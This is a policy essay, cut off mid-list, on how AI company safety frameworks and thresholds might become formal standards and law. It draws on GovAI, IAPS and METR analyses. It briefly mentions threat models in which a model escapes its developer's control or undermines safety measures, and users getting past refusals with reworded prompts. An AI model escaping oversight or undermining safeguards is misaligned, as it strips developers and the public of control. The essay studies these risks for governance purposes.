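# The case for turning AI company safety frameworks into formal standards

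## What are company safety frameworks, and how do they differ from standards?

A safety framework is a written policy in which an AI company sets out how it will keep catastrophic risks from its frontier AI at an acceptable level. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, whose capabilities could threaten public safety. Examples of these policies include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in 2023. Since then, some researchers have argued that the policies should be a first step towards shared standards and, in time, law.

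Much of that argument comes from two organisations. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research non-profit that grew out of the University of Oxford. Its researchers led the 2023 white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early outline of how law might cover such models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is an American think tank that works on policy for advanced AI.

### What a framework contains

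Three GovAI researchers, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, divide a typical framework into four parts.

The first part is risk identification. The company describes how one of its models could lead to a catastrophe, usually as a set of threat models, which are plausible paths from a model's abilities to large-scale harm. For example, a terrorist group could use a chatbot to make a pathogen, or a model could escape its developer's control. Definitions of "catastrophic" vary a little. Alaga and colleagues set the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, and admit that it is somewhat arbitrary. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) defined it as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and counted only harm that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

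In the next part, risk assessment, the company explains how it will find out what a model can do. Most of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are tests designed to detect dangerous abilities, and the company decides in advance which results would count as a warning. Under risk mitigation, it lists the safeguards it will apply at each level of ability. It may also set red lines, which are points at which it must stop training or releasing a model until it has found a way to make the model safe. The last part, risk governance, covers how the company will hold itself to these commitments, for instance by monitoring its own compliance or keeping outsiders informed of test results.

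The same four parts appear in older risk management documents, including ISO 31000, a standard for organisations of any kind, and ISO/IEC 23894, its counterpart for AI. Neither sets an acceptable level of risk for frontier models. Alaga and colleagues point out that no universal standard does, so each developer decides for itself.

The policies vary a good deal. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Nine set capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to testing that draws out a model's full abilities. These figures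 show only whether an element is present, and a single vague sentence can be enough for that. Cohere and Nvidia also give more room than the others to risks in particular fields of use, such as discrimination or insecure code.

### From a threshold to a safeguard

Most frameworks center on if-then rules, which require a company to have certain protections in place if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. The level of ability that triggers these protections is called a capability threshold.

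Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, had a threshold named CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. For biological weapons, the company can test this with an uplift trial, in which some novices work on a relevant task with the model's help and others work without it. If the novices with the model do so much better that the result meets the criterion the company has set, the model has crossed the threshold. Under the "then" half of the rule, Anthropic must protect the model's weights more strongly against theft and add measures, such as filters and monitoring, that keep users from getting the dangerous help. It can't release the model until those protections are ready.

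Actual cases have been less clear-cut. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models as a precaution, adding security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. They did so because their tests before release could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an expert assessment with advisers from some thirty countries. So the companies applied a rule closer to "if we cannot show that the model is below the threshold, then we act as though it were above".

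Some companies use more than one threshold for the same danger. At OpenAI, a model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The wording of a threshold also affects which models reach it. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, while Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. If much of the same help were already available elsewhere, the same test results could put a model above OpenAI's threshold but below Meta's.

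A capability threshold differs from a risk threshold, which is a level of expected harm, ideally expressed as a likelihood and a severity. "The model can guide a novice through making a pathogen" is a capability threshold. A risk threshold might be "The model adds more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people." To apply it, the company would have to estimate how many people might try such an attack and how often they would succeed. Few frameworks attempt this. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies often do not explicitly connect capabilities with real-world impact. Readers have to infer the risk a company is willing to accept from the safeguards it chooses.

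### The first policies and the UK guidance of 2023

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt one. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, with stricter precautions at each step up. In a statement for the British government, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company picked out as perhaps the policy's most notable feature its commitment to pause training or delay release whenever its models outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. (It weakened that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026.)

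Anthropic wrote that statement because the UK had asked frontier companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On 27 October the government issued a companion document to help readers judge what the companies sent in. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes nine processes that a good policy might include:

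1. responsible capability scaling
2. model evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
3. model reporting and information sharing
4. security controls, including for model weights
5. a channel through which outsiders can report vulnerabilities
6. identifiers of AI-generated material
7. research on the risks that AI poses
8. prevention and monitoring of misuse
9. controls and audits of training data

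Many leading companies had already committed to the second to seventh of these in July 2023. Responsible capability scaling was newer and comes closest to what a safety framework does. The guidance divides it into seven practices. A company should assess risks before it develops or deploys a model and keep monitoring them afterwards. It should set risk thresholds in advance, along with specific mitigations it commits to at each threshold, and reassess the risk that remains after mitigation. It should also fit the mitigations to each stage of deployment and prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before they are ready. Finally, it should share details with governments and other AI companies, and support all of these practices with internal accountability and outside verification.

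The guidance says thresholds should rest on specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. Companies might add a buffer, a lower threshold that triggers action early, because a model can pass the main threshold between tests. They should tell the relevant government when a model meets a threshold, and again before deployment, once the mitigations are in place. The guidance also says the science of evaluation was too new for any fixed list of tests to catch every risk reliably.

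None of these practices was binding. The government called the document a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, did not recommend any particular combination of practices, and warned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. Researchers still used it as a benchmark because it was the most detailed public description, from outside the companies, of what a framework might contain. Anderson-Samways and colleagues compared Anthropic's policy with it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues checked the companies' Bletchley statements against 42 practices drawn from it. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues at GovAI (2024) considered how specific a legal requirement should be for each of the document's nine processes.

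### The Seoul commitments and the count since

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company had acted alone until 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen companies had agreed to a common text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu in China.

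Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. According to AGORA's archive copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they chose them. They also agreed to describe how they would stay within those thresholds and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risk low enough. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, as long as it was possible to tell whether a model had breached them. They also promised to take account of emerging best practice and international standards. The commitments were voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them.

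Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, on METR's count, twelve had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All but Magic and Nvidia were among the original sixteen signatories. More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, the year of the French deadline. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral, Inflection AI and Zhipu. It also notes that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's document concerned AI that runs on devices.

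The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a newer survey of fewer companies, graded nine developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published it in July 2026. Five of the developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had frameworks. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had none, and the institute urged Mistral to publish one in full.

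### From company policy to statute

A safety framework is a policy that a company writes for itself and can rewrite whenever it likes. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards.

An industry best practice is a way of working that companies in a field broadly share. It may be only a common habit, or an industry body may write it down. For frontier AI, that body is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, which issued a paper on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024 and another on risk thresholds in June 2025. A company that departs from best practice may lose standing with its peers and customers, but it breaks no rule. Best practice can overlap with company policy. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules, reproduces a passage in which California's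 legislators found that the major developers had already made the use and publication of frameworks "an industry best practice".

A formal standard is a specification issued by a recognised standard-setting body. These bodies include ISO, the best-known international one; CEN and CENELEC in Europe; and NIST, a US federal agency. At ISO, experts from many countries draft the text, national members vote on it, and the organisation reviews it at least every five years. Any company can use a standard, and if the standard sets requirements, an outside auditor can check whether the company meets them. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

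A statute is a law that a legislature passes. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework since 1 January 2026. A regulation, in the narrow sense, is a binding rule that a government agency makes under powers given by a statute, such as the US aviation authority's detailed safety requirements for aircraft. The word has two other uses. In the European Union, a "Regulation" is itself legislation, so the EU's AI Act is a statute in the sense used here. Writers on AI policy also use "regulation" for binding public rules of every kind, as when they contrast principle-based regulation, which sets an aim and leaves the method to the company, with rule-based regulation, which prescribes specific actions or tests.

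### Presumption of conformity

EU law can link a voluntary standard to a binding statute. The statute sets a general duty, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard that turns the duty into specific steps. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the standard becomes a "harmonised standard". Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the legal duty, to the extent that the standard covers it. The EU has long used this "presumption of conformity" for products such as toys and machinery, and Article 40 of the AI Act extends it to AI.

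The company can ignore the standard and meet the duty another way, but then it has to show that its method is good enough. Despite the presumption, an authority can still act if it has evidence that a company falls short of the law. An ordinary ISO standard on the same subject does not create this presumption, even if companies use it widely, unless the European bodies adopt it and the Commission lists it.

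The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. Until a harmonised standard covers those duties, Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but the Act does not attach the presumption of conformity to the code. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree, among other things, to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. These tiers closely resemble the capability thresholds in company frameworks.

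## What path from company policy to standard did the researchers propose?

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's first safety framework took effect, a group led by GovAI researchers proposed a path from voluntary practice to law in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). Developers would try out safety practices, the successful ones would become standards, and governments would eventually make some of those standards compulsory. A year later, in a chapter for an Oxford handbook, Schuett and colleagues concluded that most requirements, even those in voluntary standards, should stay general rather than detailed for now.

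### Three problems with frontier models

Many AI laws and proposals apply to particular uses, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues argue that, because of three problems, such rules would miss some of the most serious risks from frontier models.

One is the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but individual skills can appear suddenly. Researchers had seen this with modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, although others dispute whether such jumps are real. Users also extend a model's abilities after its release by training it on specialist data, connecting it to tools or asking it to reason step by step. So a model can pass a safety test and later turn out to have the ability the test was meant to find.

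The deployment safety problem is that developers struggle to prevent harm from models they have released. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals. Developers also can't always tell harmful use from harmless use, because writing propaganda and writing a company newsletter require much the same skill from a model.

The proliferation problem arises because a trained model costs far less to use than to build. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create in 2023, so many more people can misuse one than can build one. When Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the weights on public websites within a week. Thieves might also take a model before its release.

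These problems are worse in combination, because a company could release a model without noticing a dangerous ability, and criminals could have copies by the time anyone discovered the ability. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation has to begin while a company is developing a model and continue after release.

### From trial practice to legal requirement

The researchers propose that developers first work with academics and civil society groups to pilot practices that might make development and release safer. These can grow into best practices, and then into national and international standards. Eventually governments can base legal requirements on the standards. The people who write the standards should include, at a minimum, experts in AI ethics and safety, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives. Governments would help by paying for research on testing, giving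 academics computing power, and changing what they require of the high-stakes AI systems they buy.

The path begins with companies because regulators in other fields often build on what an industry already does. EU product-safety law has relied on standards for its technical detail since the 1980s, and members of the World Trade Organization have committed to using international standards in domestic regulation as far as possible. Regulators also had little to copy into a rule in 2023, because nobody had a comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

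The white paper says less about why company practice would not be enough. It calls self-regulation an important first step but probably insufficient. Schuett and colleagues give fuller reasons. Market pressure pushes developers to spend too little on safety, especially if they think the winner of a race will take everything. An accident would also hurt people outside the company, and might cost more than the company could pay. They also argue that democratic governments should have a say in how companies develop a technology that could transform society.

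Standards are one of three building blocks in the white paper. Another is what Anderljung and colleagues call regulatory visibility. A regulator needs to know what developers are doing, through voluntary or compulsory disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection. The third is a way to make companies comply, which could be voluntary certification, licensing, or an authority that can publicly name offenders, fine them or bar them from the market.

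The researchers give no dates for these steps and no test for when a company practice is ready to become a standard, or a standard ready to become law. A government could therefore stay at the voluntary stage for years and still claim to be following the plan.

### Four minimum standards

The white paper says that under the first standards, a developer should assess the risks of a model, let outside experts check it, base release decisions on the assessed risk, and keep watching for new information afterwards.

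The risk assessment covers both a model's dangerous capabilities and its controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its developer or user intends. A capability counts as dangerous only if it makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. Anderljung and colleagues want outside testers who are skilled at drawing out a model's capabilities and have enough time and access to do so. They warn that a shallow audit could give false assurance. After release, the developer might run a lighter assessment about every three months, and should be able to withdraw the model quickly if the results are bad.

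For the release decision they sketch four levels:

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions | Releases it with no extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that can digest the scientific literature but not produce new insights | Keeps the weights from high-risk parties and monitors closely, perhaps for a year |
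| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that can help make vaccines, but also predict pathogens that escape them | Checks who its users are, limits further training and bars certain uses |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Does not release it, guards it against theft and considers deleting it |

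This is close to the if-then structure that companies later adopted in their frameworks. The hard part is deciding which row a model belongs in, and the authors could only say that better tests would be standardised, objective, cheap, safe to run and strongly indicative of real danger. Specialists largely agreed on the principles. In a survey that the white paper cites, 98% of 51 experts agreed that leading developers should assess risks before deployment, and 98% supported outside audits and red teaming. But agreement that a company should run an assessment does not settle what counts as a passing result.

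### When would a licence be justified?

Licensing would require a company to get the government's permission before it acts, whereas fines and public criticism come after it has broken a rule. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. They thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023.

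A company could need a licence to release a model, just as a drug firm has to show that it has met safety standards before it can sell a medicine. It could also need a licence to develop one, because thieves can steal unreleased models and companies use them internally. The US already does something similar for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. A development licence might require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

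In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) called for licensing regimes that cover the whole AI life cycle. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommended that governments seriously consider approval regulation, but listed several steps to take before applying it to frontier models.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, was more doubtful. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he examined the comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses a drug only after the maker has run a required minimum of experiments. He argued that a simple copy of that system would suit frontier AI badly. A later version of the paper, *An FDA for AI?* (2024), gives several reasons: the product that the government would approve is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, and the risks might spread from one place to another.

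Defining the product is a serious difficulty, and the white paper's own account of unexpected capabilities supports this. A pill stays the same after approval, whereas users can keep adding skills to a model. Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition of frontier AI is too imprecise for law. They suggest starting with general-purpose models trained with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and repeating the risk assessment to deal with later changes. A regulator could use this to decide which models to look at, but would still not know how much a model can change before it needs a new licence.

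Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford (2024) studied licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief on the work, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria or standards for testing models before release, which would take months or years to set up. Licensing might even make the public less safe by burdening smaller organisations most, hindering useful safety research and concentrating the market in a few rich companies. The brief raises many of the same concerns about disclosure, registration and auditing, so they also count against the white paper's plans for regulatory visibility.

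The white paper already addresses some of these criticisms. It recommends having standards, testing methods and expert regulators in place before strict enforcement, because premature rules could lock in bad practice. On market power, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager argue in a summary, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, that the rules would reach only a handful of well-resourced companies, since training a frontier model was likely to cost upwards of hundreds of millions of dollars in computing alone. The white paper also proposes subsidies for smaller developers and powers to act against abuse of market dominance. These answers work for firms that never try to build a frontier model, but a new company that does try would still face a barrier its established rivals had already cleared. In the 2024 chapter, Schuett and colleagues cite both sets of critics but take no position on which enforcement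 measures are best.

The US has so far declined to introduce licensing. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system for companies to share models with federal evaluators and, as a Hoover Institution paper notes, explicitly said it should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing. A month later, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the government might have created an approval system in practice. Anthropic's Claude Fable had been unavailable for weeks and OpenAI had delayed ChatGPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request, yet nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Cato is hostile to vetting in general, but this complaint fits the white paper's view that standards should come before strict enforcement. Some opponents of licensing also support government testing. The Center for Data Innovation's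 *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) favours more money for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models in partnership with developers.

Licensing would benefit big AI companies if it kept rivals out. Eight of the white paper's 24 authors, including three of the six lead authors, listed an affiliation with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab. A ninth was a contractor for OpenAI while working on the paper. In their summary, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager call suspicion about this "healthy" and ask readers to take little for granted. The white paper states that its authors do not all endorse every claim. None of this shows whether company interests shaped the text. Still, the 2024 chapter's five authors listed no AI company among their affiliations, and they leave developers at least as much room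 to choose their own methods as the white paper does.

### How detailed should a requirement be?

Schuett and colleagues place rules and principles at two ends of a scale. A 70-mile-an-hour speed limit is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. Rules are easier to check and make it clearer to companies what is required, but they go out of date and encourage gaming, as when Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests. Principles last longer and allow for new methods, but they create more uncertainty and cost more to enforce.

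To place a requirement on the scale, the authors first ask how specific it should be at most. This depends on four questions:

- How well do people understand the risks?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce them?
- How important is legal certainty?
- How closely do companies' incentives match the aim of the regulation?

Four more questions help to decide whether legislators, regulators or standards bodies should fill in the detail:

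- Who has the expertise and information?
- How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is that?
- Whose incentives fit the aim?
- Can a higher body, such as a regulator, oversee a lower one, such as a standards organisation?

The researchers' first worked example is a duty to have a safety framework. A specific version might fix the capability thresholds and prescribe which tests to run and when. An abstract version would require only that a developer have and maintain such a policy, and would describe its purpose and main parts in general terms. The researchers preferred the abstract version for the time being because the risks were poorly understood and changing quickly, attempts to set thresholds were new, best practices for dangerous-capability tests did not exist, and experts disagreed widely about which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities.

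Schuett and colleagues also did not think anyone outside the companies was ready to supply the detail. The companies had most of the expertise, along with private information about their models and safeguards. Standards bodies can be slow, particularly when many parties have to reach consensus, and might not be able to update the requirement as quickly as needed. The researchers would therefore have regulators concentrate on overseeing the frameworks that companies write, under legislation at least as specific as the Seoul commitments.

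The researchers wanted some requirements to be more specific. Reporting duties could be quite specific, because governments already knew roughly what information to ask for about a model and companies had reasons to withhold it. Security requirements could be moderately specific, because national security experts could supply some of the detail.

This advice fits awkwardly with the white paper, even though Anderljung and Schuett worked on both. The white paper called in 2023 for clear and concrete standards, which were expected to supply the substance of any regulation. The 2024 chapter warns against too much detail at every level, including in voluntary standards. The two are compatible only if the standard develops in stages, starting with a thin version that requires little more than a framework with certain parts, and becoming fuller as practice improves. A thin standard avoids locking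 in bad practice, but a weak framework could meet it as easily as a strong one unless somebody judges the framework's quality.

### Three recommendations and seven assumptions

To provide that judge, the chapter recommends that policymakers require frontier developers to follow high-level principles, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level, and that regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how they do it. It also says governments should urgently build up their regulators' expertise. Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices.

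An arrangement this close raises the danger of industry capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The danger is greater when the companies know more than the regulator and the regulator has wide discretion, and the chapter's approach involves both. Anderljung and colleagues suggest consulting a wide range of interest groups, rotating staff and making former regulators wait before they take jobs in the industry. Schuett and colleagues add that if companies dominate a standards body, the regulator should keep more of the detailed work. The regulator can also keep the power to decide whether following a standard counts as obeying the law. These are sensible precautions, but the GovAI authors still list capture as an open question in their summary.

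The chapter rests its recommendations on seven assumptions:

1. People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks change quickly.
2. Many safety practices are still new.
3. Frontier developers are best placed to improve those practices.
4. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators are better at judging company practices than at writing detailed rules.
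7. Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

The argument depends mostly on two claims, that safety practices are new and that regulators can judge them. If the practices were mature, regulators could write them into rules, and the main reason for general duties would be gone. If regulators could not tell a good framework from a bad one, a general duty would in practice be little more than self-regulation. The chapter offers limited support for the second claim. The researchers say that judging a practice is significantly easier than specifying one, and that regulators have or will soon have some of the expertise and can bring in independent experts. That may well be right, but a regulator who does not know what an adequate safeguard looks like will have trouble recognising one. The approach therefore depends on governments hiring skilled people quickly.

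The assumption about incentives supports close oversight, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not settle the choice between rules and principles. A company with the wrong incentives might interpret a general duty in its own favour, or follow a detailed rule to the letter while defeating its purpose. The assumption about uncertainty has a drawback that the researchers do not discuss. They note that the leading developers have millions of customers and are worth billions of dollars, and so can cope with vague duties. A smaller rival may not be able to, which brings back the worry about incumbents.

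Schuett and colleagues also say they would favour detailed rules if policymakers could describe safety measures that work, if people outside the companies could improve those measures as well as the companies can, or if there were a strong need for legal certainty. They expect the regime to become more rule-based over time in any case.

US nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction. The regulators' own experts first drew up specific requirements to keep the risk of a reactor meltdown acceptably low. The requirements did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and many people considered them too burdensome. From the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues point out that, unlike in AI, the regulators initially knew more than the industry did, because the US military had developed nuclear technology first. The case shows that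 a regime can start with rules when the government has the expertise to write them. It gives less reason to think that the rules will work, since the experts' requirements did not prevent a major accident.

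## How did company policies measure up against outside yardsticks?

Six leading AI companies released their safety policies on the same day as the UK guidance of October 2023. Within days, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the guidance in a review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Fifteen researchers gave each company two points for each of the 42 practices it met, one where they were unsure, and none where it fell short. Anthropic got 82% of the possible points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

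Anthropic did well partly because it alone had already published a policy on capability scaling. No company met the practices of inviting outsiders to assess its training data or preparing to withdraw a model quickly after serious misuse. All six did research to advance AI safety, but the reviewers suspected that the government had worded this practice too loosely. Their method gives easy and hard practices equal points, and it rewards companies for describing what they do, regardless of how well they do it.

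### Anthropic's first policy against the UK guidance

In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues at IAPS (2024) examined a single policy more closely, comparing Anthropic's first, which the company has since replaced, with the UK's 27 detailed recommendations on capability scaling. Four researchers each picked six recommendations they considered necessary for any such policy to do much to reduce catastrophic risk. After discussing their differences, they kept the eight that at least half of them thought essential. They combined two that concerned risk thresholds and judged the policy on the resulting seven points. They gave no scores, and their choice of points rests on the judgement of four colleagues at one think tank.

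The IAPS researchers thought Anthropic's policy was strong in several respects. Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in computing power, and to forecast future abilities. It planned for a pause. It also set targets that some safeguards had to meet, so running a test was not enough if the result was bad. For models at AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), the highest level it had sketched, Anthropic would need positive evidence that they would not undermine its safety measures. The researchers wanted other companies to copy this requirement, although they doubted that anyone could yet produce such evidence.

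The thresholds were the weakest part of Anthropic's policy. A model would reach ASL-3 if it caused a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse, and experts could easily disagree about what was significant. Anthropic also said very little about telling governments what it found. It mentioned consulting them only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that Anthropic might need to loosen its own restrictions. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted companies to alert governments much earlier, at ASL-3 or ASL-4.

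Anthropic also planned outside audits only at ASL-4, whereas the IAPS researchers wanted outsiders to verify test results from ASL-3, where a model could already add substantially to the risk of mass deaths. They pointed to aviation, in which manufacturers inspect their suppliers and governments inspect the manufacturers. They cited the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in 2024 after those inspections failed, which shows why the checks matter but also that several layers of them can miss a fault.

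### Tolerances for accidents that kill a thousand people

Anderson-Samways and colleagues used societal risk tolerance in place of the vague thresholds. This is the yearly frequency of accidents with many deaths that a regulator or industry will accept. They relied on a 2016 survey by Flamberg and colleagues, which covered several countries and industries but was not exhaustive. For accidents that kill 1,000 people or more, the maximum tolerated frequency ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the loosest limit in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter. The strictest limit, for hazardous facilities in the Czech Republic, may be unrealistic for many of them. Regulators often set a second, "broadly acceptable" level about 100 times lower than the maximum.

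The IAPS researchers tentatively suggested that companies put ASL-4 within the range of maximum tolerances and ASL-3 a hundred times lower. If a company chose 1 in 10,000 a year for ASL-4, ASL-3 would begin at 1 in a million a year.

Anthropic's tentative threshold was much higher. A model would reach ASL-4 for misuse when AI became the primary source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. The IAPS researchers took this to mean that AI would have to add as much risk as all other sources combined. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated in 2017 that, without AI, the chance of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people was above 1% a year. If that risk is taken as 1 in 100 a year, Anthropic's threshold would be 100 times the highest tolerance in the survey and 100 million times the lowest.

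Reaching ASL-4 would have triggered stronger safeguards, so this comparison does not mean that Anthropic was willing to accept a 1% yearly chance of disaster. The IAPS threshold likewise applies to risk before any safeguards, whereas industrial tolerances usually concern the risk that remains once safeguards are working. The factor of 100 is therefore better evidence that Anthropic would strengthen its safeguards late than that it would leave the danger in place.

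It is also unclear which industry makes a fair comparison. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a British limit for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss one for fixed installations and tunnels. For 1,000 deaths, the British regulator considers a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable, while the Swiss regulator sets the limit at 1 in a billion. An AI model may have users all over the world, so a limit meant for one site could be far too strict or irrelevant.

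### Why a relative threshold moves

Anthropic's ASL-4 threshold was relative, because it depended on the size of the AI risk compared with the risk from other causes. An absolute threshold fixes the amount of risk that AI may add. The table shows what happens to each threshold if the non-AI risk of a bioweapons disaster changes.

| Non-AI risk per year | AI risk that reaches the relative threshold | AI risk that reaches an absolute threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
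|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If advances in biotechnology raised the baseline to 1 in 10, AI could become almost ten times as dangerous as the original threshold allowed without reaching ASL-4. If better biosecurity cut the baseline to 1 in 1,000, a model that added a risk of 1 in 500 would cross the threshold even though the model had not changed. A company could also choose an estimate of the baseline high enough to keep even a very dangerous model below the threshold.

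Even with an absolute threshold, companies need a baseline, because somebody has to work out which disasters would have happened without AI. Koessler and colleagues at GovAI agree that companies should express the added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they point out that nobody has settled whether the baseline should include existing AI systems. If it includes competitors' systems, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

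Several companies later made their policies depend partly on what competitors do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed it to consider weaker safeguards if another developer had passed the same threshold without equivalent protections. Such clauses are understandable, because holding back a model may achieve little if an equally dangerous one is already available, but they also let the least careful company lower the standard for everyone.

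### Can anyone measure a risk of 1 in 10,000?

Nobody can verify such a small risk by waiting for accidents. Being 95% confident that the yearly chance is no higher than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a disaster. Aircraft engineers work to a tighter limit, one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but they can estimate the risk from parts they have tested many times. AI developers have no comparable record of how often terrorists try to use a chatbot, or how often they succeed.

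Anderson-Samways and colleagues admit that very low probabilities are hard to measure. They respond by setting stricter tolerances for larger disasters, such as those that could kill 10,000 or a million people, and by adding qualitative thresholds to the numerical ones for risks that are hard to estimate even subjectively. A company can use this approach to decide how cautious to be, but not to determine whether its model exceeds a numerical threshold.

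Koessler and colleagues take the difficulty further and give numbers a smaller role. They note that there is little data from past incidents, that the models of how harm might occur are underdeveloped, and that companies know about their systems while governments hold the intelligence on possible attackers. They therefore recommend three steps:

1. A company decides how much risk would be too much.
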